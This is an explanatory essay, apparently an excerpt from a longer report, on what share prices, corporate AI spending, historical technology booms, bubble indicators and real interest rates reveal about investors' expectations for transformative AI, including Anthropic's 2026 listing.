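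Five years without dividends is plausible, since Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic to spend more cash than it takes in until 2030. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic can fund its growth until 2031 with its existing cash, plus about $105 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale. If it has to issue more shares, each share will represent a smaller part of the company, and the required profit will rise. Using the fully diluted share count raises the required profit by 13%.

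Revenue of $400 billion is about five times the October rate, so sales would have to grow by 38% a year, a sharp slowdown for a company whose revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. Apple reported revenue of $391 billion and a profit of $94 billion for its 2024 financial year, so the closing price is what we would expect if investors thought Anthropic would be about as big and as profitable in 2031 as Apple was in 2024. Apple reached that size without any visible jump in economic growth, so an investor could pay $97.17 without believing in AGI.

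The profit margin is the hardest of these numbers to guess, and changing it alone gives very different pictures of 2031:

| Profit as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in 2031 ($ billion) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% |
| 15% | 670 | 52% |
| 25% | 400 | 38% |
| 40% | 250 | 25% |

The share price is the same in every row, but customers spend four times as much on Anthropic's AI in the first row as in the last. If competition lowers profit margins, AI has to spread much further through the economy to justify the same price. So someone who expects AI to be cheap and used everywhere can agree on the share price with someone who expects it to be a profitable niche product.

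The price is also an average over good and bad outcomes. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that the shares will end up worthless, the company must average $200 billion of profit in the other outcomes, which takes $800 billion of revenue at a 25% margin. Anthropic's computing contracts make such extremes more likely by adding fixed costs. A company with $400 billion of revenue and $300 billion of fixed costs makes $100 billion before tax, but if its revenue is 10% lower, its profit is 40% lower.

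Prices this sensitive to assumptions can move a long way without any news about AI. The same calculation gives a required revenue of about $340 billion at the offer price, $460 billion when trading opened and $400 billion at the close. Only about 7% of the issued shares were on sale in the offering, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price. A month earlier, some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its financial results, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

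A company's share price can also rise without investors becoming more optimistic about AI. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. By the first close of trading, its value had risen about 8.5-fold, but its quarterly revenue had risen about 12-fold over roughly the same period, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue than they had a year before.

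### Which shares rose after ChatGPT?

Comparing companies avoids some of these problems, because a researcher can see which ones gained from AI news without working out what any share should cost. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) did this for the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using an event study, which compares prices around the date of a news event with prices at other times.

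The researchers first rated how far generative AI could help with or take over 19,265 work tasks. About 14% were directly exposed and another 22% indirectly, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The researchers next scored each company by the jobs its employees do, so a company with many programmers scored higher than one with many nurses. They then sorted the companies into five equal groups by score and calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed. If the most exposed group gains 2% and the least exposed loses 3%, this portfolio earns 5%.

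The portfolio earned 5% in the two weeks after the release, and 9.4% by the end of March 2023, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The gains were larger for companies with more data of their own, and did not come from companies that sell AI products. Whelan notes in slides on the study that the result also holds after adjusting for industry and for several standard explanations of share returns.

This is decent evidence that investors quickly saw AI as a way to cut companies' labour costs, and the companies' later hiring and profits support that reading. But a 5% gap between two groups of shares does not show whether the economy as a whole would gain. If a company replaces a $60,000 employee with a $10,000 AI service, its owners gain $50,000 a year, but much of that may be income the employee loses. The study also covers only one event. Other news in December 2022 could have favoured the same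 companies, and adjusting for industry and company type only partly corrects for this.

### What would justify the spending?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use companies' spending on AI to calculate the smallest jump in the productivity of AI equipment that would let those companies break even. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres. Their combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They will lose money on this spending unless the equipment becomes much more productive.

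In their model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, and a quarter of it wears out each year. The five companies' $155 billion in 2022 just replaced what wore out, so they must have owned about $620 billion of equipment. If productivity is then multiplied by m, their spending from 2024 to 2027 has three parts:

- $155 billion to replace worn-out equipment in the first year
- $620 billion × (m − 1) to expand
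- $620 billion × m × 25% × 3 to replace what wears out over the next three years

Actual and forecast spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. This jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. He looked at which tasks AI could do and predicted that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

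Wachter and Wachter get their most striking figures by further assuming that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. AI makes up about 8% of the economy in 2030 if neither jump happens and 39% if both do. With both jumps, GDP is 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been (the paper's introduction says about 40). They chose 50% to express maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from anyone's spending, so the high figure is not a forecast that companies have backed with money.

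Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of an AI-driven jump in productivity in each year after 2030. Companies in the S&P 500 index pay dividends of about 1% of their share price, and Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation. Dividends must then grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. If all of that growth comes from jumps that each add 169% to productivity, the chance of a jump must be about 4% a year (7 ÷ 169). This estimate is very rough, because dividends grow for many reasons besides AI and companies can raise the dividend per share by buying back shares.

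About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is also forecast spending, and none of the five companies had given official figures for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, m would be 2.4. The value of m also ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or may each be building for a market that only one of them can win. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* treats the spending as good evidence of what the companies believe, but points out that deriving a growth forecast from those beliefs takes many assumptions.

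The spending is also not independent of Anthropic's share price. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on computing that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to use. If Anthropic's customers buy less than it expects, both signals will prove too optimistic for the same reason.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

An accountant who expects AI to take her job might buy AI shares as insurance and pay more for them than the companies' likely profits justify. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of a leap in AI that hurts households is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to other shares.

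The leap makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to households, so a 1% chance of it affects prices about as much as a 3% chance of a harmless one would. AI companies' dividends more than triple in the leap, while other companies' rise by a fifth. If the yearly chance of the leap is 0.1%, AI shares cost about 10% more than other shares per dollar of dividends. At 0.5% they cost 40% more, and at 1% they cost twice as much. A 20% chance that the leap kills everyone only reduces that last figure to 1.7 times.

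Fear can also lower the revenue that Anthropic's share price implies, because investors may buy the shares as insurance. If they would accept a return of 7% a year instead of 10%, the revenue needed in 2031 to justify the price drops from $400 billion to $350 billion, with everything else the same. It drops further if buyers in 2031 also pay extra for the insurance.

The direct evidence for this effect is thin. Chen points out that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the gap reflects faster earnings growth. To separate worry from optimism, a researcher could start by looking at who owns the shares. If worry matters, people in exposed jobs should hold more AI shares than people in safe jobs who expect the same profits from AI. A researcher could test this by combining brokerage records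 with a survey.

News about safety nets would be another test of whether investors hold AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs or because they are optimistic about AI companies. If a government promised generous support to workers who lose their jobs to AI, households would need less insurance, so shares held for that reason should fall. Optimists would have no reason to sell, as long as the government didn't fund the support by taxing AI companies.

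Anthropic's listing is also a rough test of whether households had been overpaying for other AI shares because they could not buy Anthropic. If they had, those shares should have lost some of their premium once Anthropic was available. Many AI shares did fall that autumn, and American share indexes reached seven-month lows on the day of the listing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. But investors were also worried about the cost of data centres, which would explain the same fall.

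Poor returns on AI shares would not by themselves show whether fear or excessive optimism had explained their price. People accept poor returns on insurance, so AI shares should do worse than others on average if people buy them out of fear, but they would also do worse if buyers had been too optimistic. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what profits the buyers expected when they bought. Only an optimist's forecast would be high enough to justify the price.

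## How reliable has investor enthusiasm for new technology been?

Nobody knows yet whether buyers of AI shares are too optimistic, but we know how earlier technology booms ended. Investors in those booms were often right that the technology would matter, but they were wrong to expect profits within a few years, and they mostly bought companies that did not end up profiting from it.

### Railways, the internet and expert systems

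Britain's first railways between large cities paid good dividends in the 1830s, and in the 1840s investors rushed to fund hundreds more lines. At its peak, railway investment reached 6.7% of British national income, according to *Could the AI bubble burst?* in The Indian Express. For comparison, the $755 billion that the five big data-centre builders were forecast to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost roughly two thirds of their value over the next five years. Many new lines served small towns or ran close to a competitor's, and earned far less than their backers had hoped. But about 90% of what the boom built became a lasting part of the network. Passengers and factories gained, as did landowners who had sold at boom prices.

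Investors in the late 1990s correctly expected people to shop, read and talk online. Even so, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the exchange where most technology companies list, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and more than half of the listed internet companies had failed by 2004. Some had a sound idea too early. Webvan, an online grocer, went bankrupt in 2001, about two decades before buying groceries online became common. Choosing the right company was also hard. Google and Facebook were not yet on the stock market, and Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value before they recovered. Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Its business kept growing, but its shares took 25 years to return to their peak.

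In the 1980s, investors and large companies put money into expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Some worked. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' orders included the right parts, and reported large savings. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had thought of. Start-ups also sold special computers for running AI software, but that market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary machines became fast enough to do the job for less. Anyone who thought in 1985 that AI would one day matter was right, but today's language models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and most of the companies that sell them did not exist then.

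| Boom | Did the technology matter? | Did it pay when investors expected? | Did they pick the companies that profited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Internet, late 1990s | Yes | No, often years too early | Mostly no |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Only in narrow uses | No | No |

A record of two successes out of three probably overstates investors' ability to spot important technologies. People remember the railway and internet booms partly because those technologies succeeded, and have forgotten many booms in technologies that didn't. Neither railways nor the internet produced the explosive growth that some people expect from AI, so being right about the internet required a much less extreme prediction than being right about transformative AI would.

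### A boom and a bust without a mistake

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi describe how shares in a new technology could soar and then collapse even if every investor behaved rationally.

While only a few small companies use a new technology, its failure would hardly affect anyone's income. Investors can spread that risk across many holdings, so they accept a fairly low return. If the technology does well, the rest of the economy adopts it, and a disappointment would then hurt wages and most other investments at the same time. Investors want a higher return for taking that risk, so they will pay less for the same profits.

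In a simplified example where a company is expected to earn the same profit every year, its share price is the yearly profit per share divided by the return investors want.

| Stage | Expected yearly profit per share | Return investors want | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies try the technology | $5 | 5% | $100 |
| The trials go well | $10 | 5% | $200 |
| The whole economy adopts it | $12 | 10% | $120 |

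The price doubles and then falls by 40%, although expected profits rise at every stage. Investors can't be sure of selling at the top, because they don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt a technology. Many technologies are never adopted. A historian who looks only at those that were will see repeated booms and busts, and may conclude that investors should have known better.

### Expecting more of the same

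Behavioural economists think that investors make a predictable mistake by extrapolating, meaning that they expect prices to keep doing what they have been doing. If a share rises by 10% a year for two years, some people buy it because they expect another 10%, and their buying helps to produce it. Eventually there are fewer new buyers and the price rises by only 2%. Some disappointed extrapolators sell, the price falls, and others then expect it to keep falling. A crash can start this way without any bad news about the technology.

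*Bubble Beliefs*, a study described in The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025), found that during past booms analysts forecast extraordinary profits and further price rises, while few investors bet on a fall. Research by Brunnermeier and Nagel, which The Evidence-Based Investor recounts, found that hedge funds bought technology shares during the dot-com boom instead of betting against them, hoping to sell before the crash.

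### What happened after 40 industry booms

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) estimates how often booms in American industries end in a crash, counting the booms that didn't as well as those that did. It found 40 cases since 1928 in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the stock market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. In 21 of the 40 cases, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which the study counts as a crash. Across all industries and periods, the chance of a crash within two years was 14%.

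The chance of a crash was higher after bigger rises:

| Minimum rise over two years | Share that crashed, US | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Yet investors who bought an industry's stocks after they had doubled roughly broke even on average over the next two years, about the same as the rest of the stock market. The 21 industries that crashed returned −42%, and the 19 that didn't returned 46%. This partly supports Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, because a large rise alone did not predict unusually poor returns. The average return fell clearly behind the market only after rises of 125% or more.

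Timing was difficult even for someone who correctly expected a crash. Prices peaked about half a year after first doubling, and rose another 30% on average in the meantime. Robert Shiller warned in December 1996 that American shares were too expensive. Their prices then doubled, and even at their lowest point in 2003 were higher than when he warned about them.

Greenwood and colleagues found that booms were more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile, the rise had recently sped up, companies were issuing many new shares, and young companies had risen more than old ones. Over two years, an investor who used these signs could have beaten a fund holding every industry by at least 10 percentage points. In the American data, sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. This matters for AI because defenders of today's share prices often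 point to AI companies' rapid sales growth.

Forty cases is a small sample, and they overlap. Four are different parts of the dot-com boom. Crash rates were similar in 107 booms in 31 other countries, though many of those booms also happened at the same time.

The results fit extrapolation better than they fit Pastor and Veronesi's model. In that model, prices fall because investors gradually demand a higher return, so the fall should be gradual, but 17 of the 21 crashes included a single month in which the industry lost at least 20%. Greenwood and colleagues add that the model can perhaps explain how far prices fall, but not why bigger booms crash more often. Extrapolation explains both the booms and their more frequent crashes, because a longer run of gains pushes prices further from what the companies are worth. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop a theory of extrapolation,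 so they are not neutral judges. Greenwood and colleagues admit that crashes don't settle the question, because rational investors might keep raising their estimates on good news until they learn something disappointing.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares set records in early October 2026 and then fell for most of two months. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, is a reasonable measure of the fall because technology companies dominate it.

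| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq 100 and Nvidia reach record highs |
| 2 November | The Nasdaq 100 is more than 10% below its record |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq Composite drops 5.5% in a day |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq 100 closes 19.8% below its record, and the S&P 500 11.6% below |
| 25 November | The Nasdaq 100 is briefly 20% below its record |
| 1 December | The S&P 500 is 5.3% below its record, and Nvidia about 34% below |

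These figures come from MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?*, Head Topics' *Bärenmarkt droht*, Mint's *Nasdaq 100 plunges nearly 5%, briefly enters bear-market zone* and The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

Individual companies fell much further than the indexes. Nvidia lost almost half its value, then partly recovered. By mid-November, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was about 74% below its high. Cabot Wealth cites an estimate that AI shares had lost about $13 trillion from their 2026 highs. Investors moved some of their money into health care and retail companies, which is one reason the S&P 500 fell much less than AI shares did.

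The Nasdaq Composite rebounded by about 8% in late November and ended the month down only 3.8%, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). The Standard's *S&P 500, Nasdaq open lower as AI rebound fizzles, Fed in focus* reports that it opened lower again on 2 December. It is too early to say whether the fall is over. The economist Paul Krugman points out that the dot-com crash began with a fall of about this size, followed by a period of calm and then a much bigger fall.

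### Had investors learned anything about AI?

Journalists and market analysts named at least six causes for the autumn fall:

| Reported cause | What the news was about |
|---|---|
| High inflation and an expected rise in interest rates | The cost of borrowing |
| Proposed American tariffs on 14 trading partners | Trade |
| The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections | Regulation and limits on data centres |
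| Nvidia's chief executive leaving, and questions about its accounts and exports to China | One company |
| Doubts that spending on data centres will pay off | Profits |
| Fear that AI agents will replace business software | What AI can do |

Only the fear about software was directly about AI's capabilities. Investors feared that AI agents like Anthropic's would be good enough to do the work for which companies now buy expensive software licences. On 17 November, shares in Salesforce fell by 9.5%, apparently without any specific news, and 57 of 62 other large software companies also lost value.

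The companies' results gave little sign that doubts about data-centre spending reflected disappointment with AI, which would lead customers to buy less of it. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in the middle of the sell-off, well above analysts' expectations. Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers told MarketWatch that investors had assumed all AI spending was money well spent, and were now questioning that. Their doubt is about whether the owners of data centres will get their money back, which might not happen even if AI keeps improving.

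AI shares fell several times in 2026 after progress in AI. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) gives three examples. New abilities in Anthropic's Claude Cowork set off a selloff in software shares, a Google method for running models with much less memory hurt makers of memory chips, and a cheap model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI led to wider losses in July. Each advance was a reason to raise estimates of what AI could do or how widely people would use it. AI and chip shares also fell worldwide in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, but chip shares recovered within about a week.

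Higher interest rates can lower share prices without changing anyone's view of AI. A payment of $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45 today to an investor who wants 8% a year, and $17.84 to one who wants 9%. That 17% drop is nearly as large as the fall in the Nasdaq 100. But interest rates don't fully explain the autumn fall in share prices, because the yield on two-year American government bonds had already risen by more than a percentage point between December 2025 and October 2026, while AI shares were climbing to their records.

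Investors changed their holdings faster than analysts changed their forecasts. Business Insider Japan reports a Bank of America survey in which the percentage of fund managers holding more technology stocks than usual, minus the percentage holding fewer, fell from 37% to 12% in a month, the largest monthly fall since 2006. Analysts still expected technology companies' profits to grow by 40.3% in 2027. Investors may have become more nervous while the outlook for profits stayed good, as in Pastor and Veronesi's model, or analysts may be slow to accept bad news. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research on past crashes in which optimism usually lasted until well after prices had collapsed.

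### The case that it was a bubble

Krugman bases his diagnosis on the "Buffett indicator", the total value of American shares divided by GDP. At the end of September it was well above its dot-com peak, and AI companies accounted for most of its recent rise. A return to its 2019 level would wipe out about $25 trillion in share value. The indicator is appealing because it needs no forecast of demand for AI, but this is also a weakness, since share prices depend on future profits and the indicator uses only current GDP. Krugman accepts that much faster growth, or a shift of income from workers to owners, could justify a higher ratio. But he doubts that today's AI companies would collect the extra profits, because they face cheap competitors such as Chinese models that anyone can download. He also says he is less sure about AI than he was about the American housing bubble 20 years ago.

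Central bankers have worried about the losses if investors change their minds. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warned in November that share prices rested on very high expectations for profits despite a very uncertain outlook. The Brussels Times reports that he also pointed to euro area households' growing exposure to AI through investment funds, and to the industry's heavy borrowing for investments that could reach $5.5 trillion by 2030. His warning can be sound even if a crash is unlikely, because a regulator should prepare for a very costly event that has only a 10% chance.

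Rapid growth in borrowing is one of the better-tested danger signs. When credit and asset prices both grow quickly in the same part of the economy, the chance of a financial crisis within three years has been about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. According to a summary by ot.gr, the columnist Justin Fox thinks the United States is getting close to those conditions.

Researchers at London Business School and Cambridge put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, advise business leaders to prepare for a crash. The study used language models to search almost 796,000 articles from The Economist for coverage like that of 22 past bubbles, such as tales of easy gains, warnings from regulators and complaints about high prices (Portfolio.hu, *Közel a piaci összeomlás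 egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása*, 2026).

The 97% is the probability of being in a bubble, which is different from the probability of a crash soon. There are also good reasons to doubt that it is so high:

- Two other models in the same study gave about 40%.
- Given one month from a bubble and one ordinary month, the researchers' preferred index was higher for the bubble month 74% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.
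- The language models already knew which booms had ended in crashes, which may have influenced how they read the old articles.

A test that good might, for example, raise an alarm in 60% of bubble months and 25% of ordinary ones. If one month in five belongs to a bubble, 12% of all months would be bubble months with an alarm and 20% would be ordinary months with an alarm. An alarm would therefore mean a 38% chance of a bubble (12 ÷ 32). An unusually high reading should be stronger evidence of a bubble than an ordinary alarm, but such readings are rare, so there are few past cases against which to check a figure like 97%.

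Financial journalists also give many false alarms. Their articles implied an average 20% chance of a severe crash within six months, but such crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) reports that the implied chance never fell below 12% in 170 years. Because some warnings are always present, the researchers look for an increase. After their index of warnings began to rise, the Nasdaq tended to do much worse over the next year or two, though warnings often came years before the peak.

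*Bubble Beliefs* supports the opposite view. It found that the press hardly mentioned bubbles during past booms, which led The Irish Times to suggest in November 2025 that talk of an AI bubble might be reassuring. AI shares then rose for most of another year before falling sharply, so both views have some support. Researchers disagree on whether many warnings are a good or bad sign, so neither reading should count for much.

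### Profits and order books

People who deny there is a bubble often point to the earnings multiple, the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $4 has a multiple of 25. If its price falls by 34%, as Nvidia's had by December, and its profit grows by the 40% that analysts forecast for the sector, it will cost $66 and earn $5.60. Its multiple will then be about 12, which is cheap for a growing company.

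American shares look extremely expensive by another measure, Shiller's version of the multiple, which divides the price by average profits over the past ten years. For the S&P 500, it is almost as high as before the dot-com crash. It differs from the multiple based on forecast profits because AI-related profits are recent and analysts expect them to grow. If those profits last, Shiller's multiple overstates how expensive shares are. But if they come from a building boom that lasts only a few years, the forecasts are too high and shares are more expensive than the forecast-based multiple suggests.

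Defenders also point to order backlogs, which are signed contracts that suppliers have not yet fulfilled. Telecom companies in the 1990s laid cable that nobody had agreed to use, whereas AI companies have booked much of the new computing capacity in advance. The analyst Nicholas Mersch told Investing News Network that the capacity being built is also being used. But some customers may be unable to pay for what they have ordered. Anthropic alone has promised Google and Amazon $221 billion, which it can pay only if its sales keep growing fast or investors keep funding it. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, claims that suppliers fund almost all of Nvidia's customers. He probably exaggerates, but such circular financing does make some of the orders weaker evidence of demand.

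Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, used an "AI Bubble Meter" to judge whether a bubble was close to bursting. In October the firm scored bubble conditions at 83 out of 100, but scored the credit and interest rate pressures that have ended past booms at only 34. Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni's Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet* reports that the S&P 500 had fallen by 20% or more within two years in only 9% of similar cases since 1965. The index has stayed well short of such a fall, so the forecast has held so far, although it gave investors in AI shares little warning of what happened the next month. The 9% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from 54 quarters, many of them from the same few booms.

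### How much should a boom or a crash change a forecast?

A crash in AI shares should make little difference to anyone's view of AI's long-run effect, because crashes have followed both important and disappointing technologies. Take someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be transformative. Suppose a crash along the way has a 50% chance if AI will be transformative, and a 60% chance if it won't. After a crash, the probability should be

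(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 26%.

Even if the two chances were 40% and 70%, the answer would be 20%. That is a noticeable change, but far from a refutation.

A boom can be stronger evidence, since investors are more likely to get excited about a technology that works. But most people who follow AI have already seen what excited the investors, such as better models and fast-growing sales. If they raise their forecast for that progress, and then raise it again by the same amount because share prices reacted to it, they count much of the same evidence twice.

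The reason for a crash in AI shares matters more than its size. If shares fell because customers were cancelling contracts and data centres stood idle, that would be evidence that AI was less useful than people had thought, but a fall caused by higher interest rates or the arrival of a cheaper model would not be. A long slump could still delay advanced AI, whatever its cause, because companies that rely on borrowed money would have to build fewer data centres.

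## Do interest rates show that investors expect transformative AI?

A government bond pays the same amount whichever companies profit from AI, so interpreting its price avoids much of the guesswork involved in interpreting share prices. In early 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bonds could therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save for then. If many investors expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (the return on lending after inflation). Long-term real rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither.

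Low real rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of an AI boom or catastrophe in the next few decades. But it is hard to tell from rates whether investors see a smaller chance, because a 10% chance of either would barely change the yield on a 30-year bond.

### Turning the argument into a formula

Suppose a saver expects to consume twice as much next year as this year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her once she does. She will lend a dollar today only if she gets at least two back, which is an interest rate of 100%. The general version takes four steps:

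1. An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. The number γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
2. Money next year counts for less because people are impatient, at a yearly rate ρ, and because they may not live to spend it. The yearly risk of extinction is δ.
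3. A dollar lent at the real rate r grows to e^r dollars in a year. Savers have no reason to lend more or less when 1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × the average of e^(−γx), where x is the growth of log consumption (almost the same as percentage growth when growth is slow).
4. If x follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(−γx) is e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

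r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus extinction risk, plus expected growth multiplied by people's dislike of uneven consumption (γ), minus an allowance for uncertainty. A bad year hurts people more than an equally good year helps them, so when growth is uncertain they save as a precaution, which lowers the rate. This effect is tiny in normal times. If γ is 1, the rate falls by 0.02 percentage points when growth typically misses its average by 2 points, and by 2 points when it typically misses by 20.

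If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is certain to be 2%, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues point out that if growth were certain to be 30%, the real rate would be 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

In a later draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines "aligned" transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI as technology that causes human extinction. AI that added a percentage point or two to growth would fit neither definition, although it could change many people's lives.

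### A 30-year bond with some chance of a boom

Nobody can be certain of 30% growth, so it is more useful to ask how much a chance of it would raise rates. With the same impatience and γ, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $41 and yields 3% if everyone knows that growth will be 2%.

Now suppose there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% a year from year ten. By year 30, people would consume hundreds of times as much as today, so $100 would be worth almost nothing to them. Buyers are therefore paying almost entirely for the $100 they would receive if growth doesn't jump.

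| Chance of a boom from year ten | Price of the bond | Yearly yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $31 | 3.95% |
| 50% | $20 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of a boom lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yield. A 10% chance that everyone dies before the bond pays out would add the same amount. The 30-year real rate in the United States rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, so ordinary movements can easily obscure an effect this small.

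With a 50% chance of a boom, the bond yields only 5.3%, because its buyers care most about the futures in which they are still fairly poor and need the money. Putting average growth, about 11% a year over the 30 years, into the formula would ignore the uncertainty and give a yield of about 12%, which is too high.

The effect on yields also depends on when the boom starts. A 10% chance of a boom starting in year ten does not change the 10-year yield and adds about 0.5 percentage points to the 20-year yield. With a start in year five, a 10% chance adds about 0.8 points to the 10-year yield, and a 50% chance raises it from 3% to 7.7%. Low real rates are therefore the strongest evidence against confident forecasts of a boom within a few years. Chow and colleagues likewise concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of zero to ten years.

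### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

Several earlier studies found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues think this is largely because those studies used poor measures of real rates. Many used short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy, so high rates can coincide with low growth for a while. The studies also had to estimate expected inflation, usually from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead, so a study that relied on past inflation would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

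Chow and colleagues instead used yields on inflation-protected bonds. For a wider group of 89 countries, most of which have no such bonds, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary yields. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues find in the newest version of their paper, from 2026, that medium-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth and when faster growth follows.

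In the 2023 draft, real rates rose by about half a point on average when expected growth rose by one percentage point, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. That suggests γ is closer to 0.5 than to 1. Using the lower γ hardly changes the result for the worked bond, since a 10% chance of a boom adds 0.33 points instead of 0.35.

Changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The draft describes a plan to use patents to isolate the effect of growth expectations on rates but reports no results from it, so its regressions show only a correlation. Expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any country in the data, so applying that correlation to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

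### Long-term rates in 2023 and since

When Chow and colleagues first made their argument, long-term real rates were low in several countries. The American 30-year rate averaged 0.7% over 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. A 100-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3% even before subtracting inflation.

These figures also show how rough the formula is. The bond in the example yields 3% with no AI boom, but the actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. That gap of 1.4 points is four times the effect of a 10% chance of a boom. We could close it by assuming more patient savers or a lower γ, but then the baseline is a guess, and so is any small probability we infer from the difference between the baseline and the actual rate.

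Real rates have risen since their 2020 lows. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the American natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since then. If AI caused all of a one-point rise in the yield on the bond in the worked example, investors would be putting the chance of a boom at about 26%, but if AI caused none of the rise, they might be putting it at zero.

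Most of the rise in long-term real yields since 2020 came before investors had much reason to react to chatbots, which makes AI a less likely explanation. Summing Christensen and Rudebusch's daily averages gives a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the 10-year yield on American inflation-protected bonds between January 2020 and September 2025. That yield began 2020 close to zero and had already reached 1.6% by the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Expected returns for years six to ten rose more, by about 2 points, so investors may have changed their minds later about the more distant future.

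Christensen and Rudebusch looked for the cause of the rise in the natural rate by adding up its changes in the three days around each kind of news. News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise. Meetings of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, accounted for none of it, and the natural rate fell around major AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and acknowledge that beliefs about AI may change through earnings calls, rumours and gradual use rather than on release dates.

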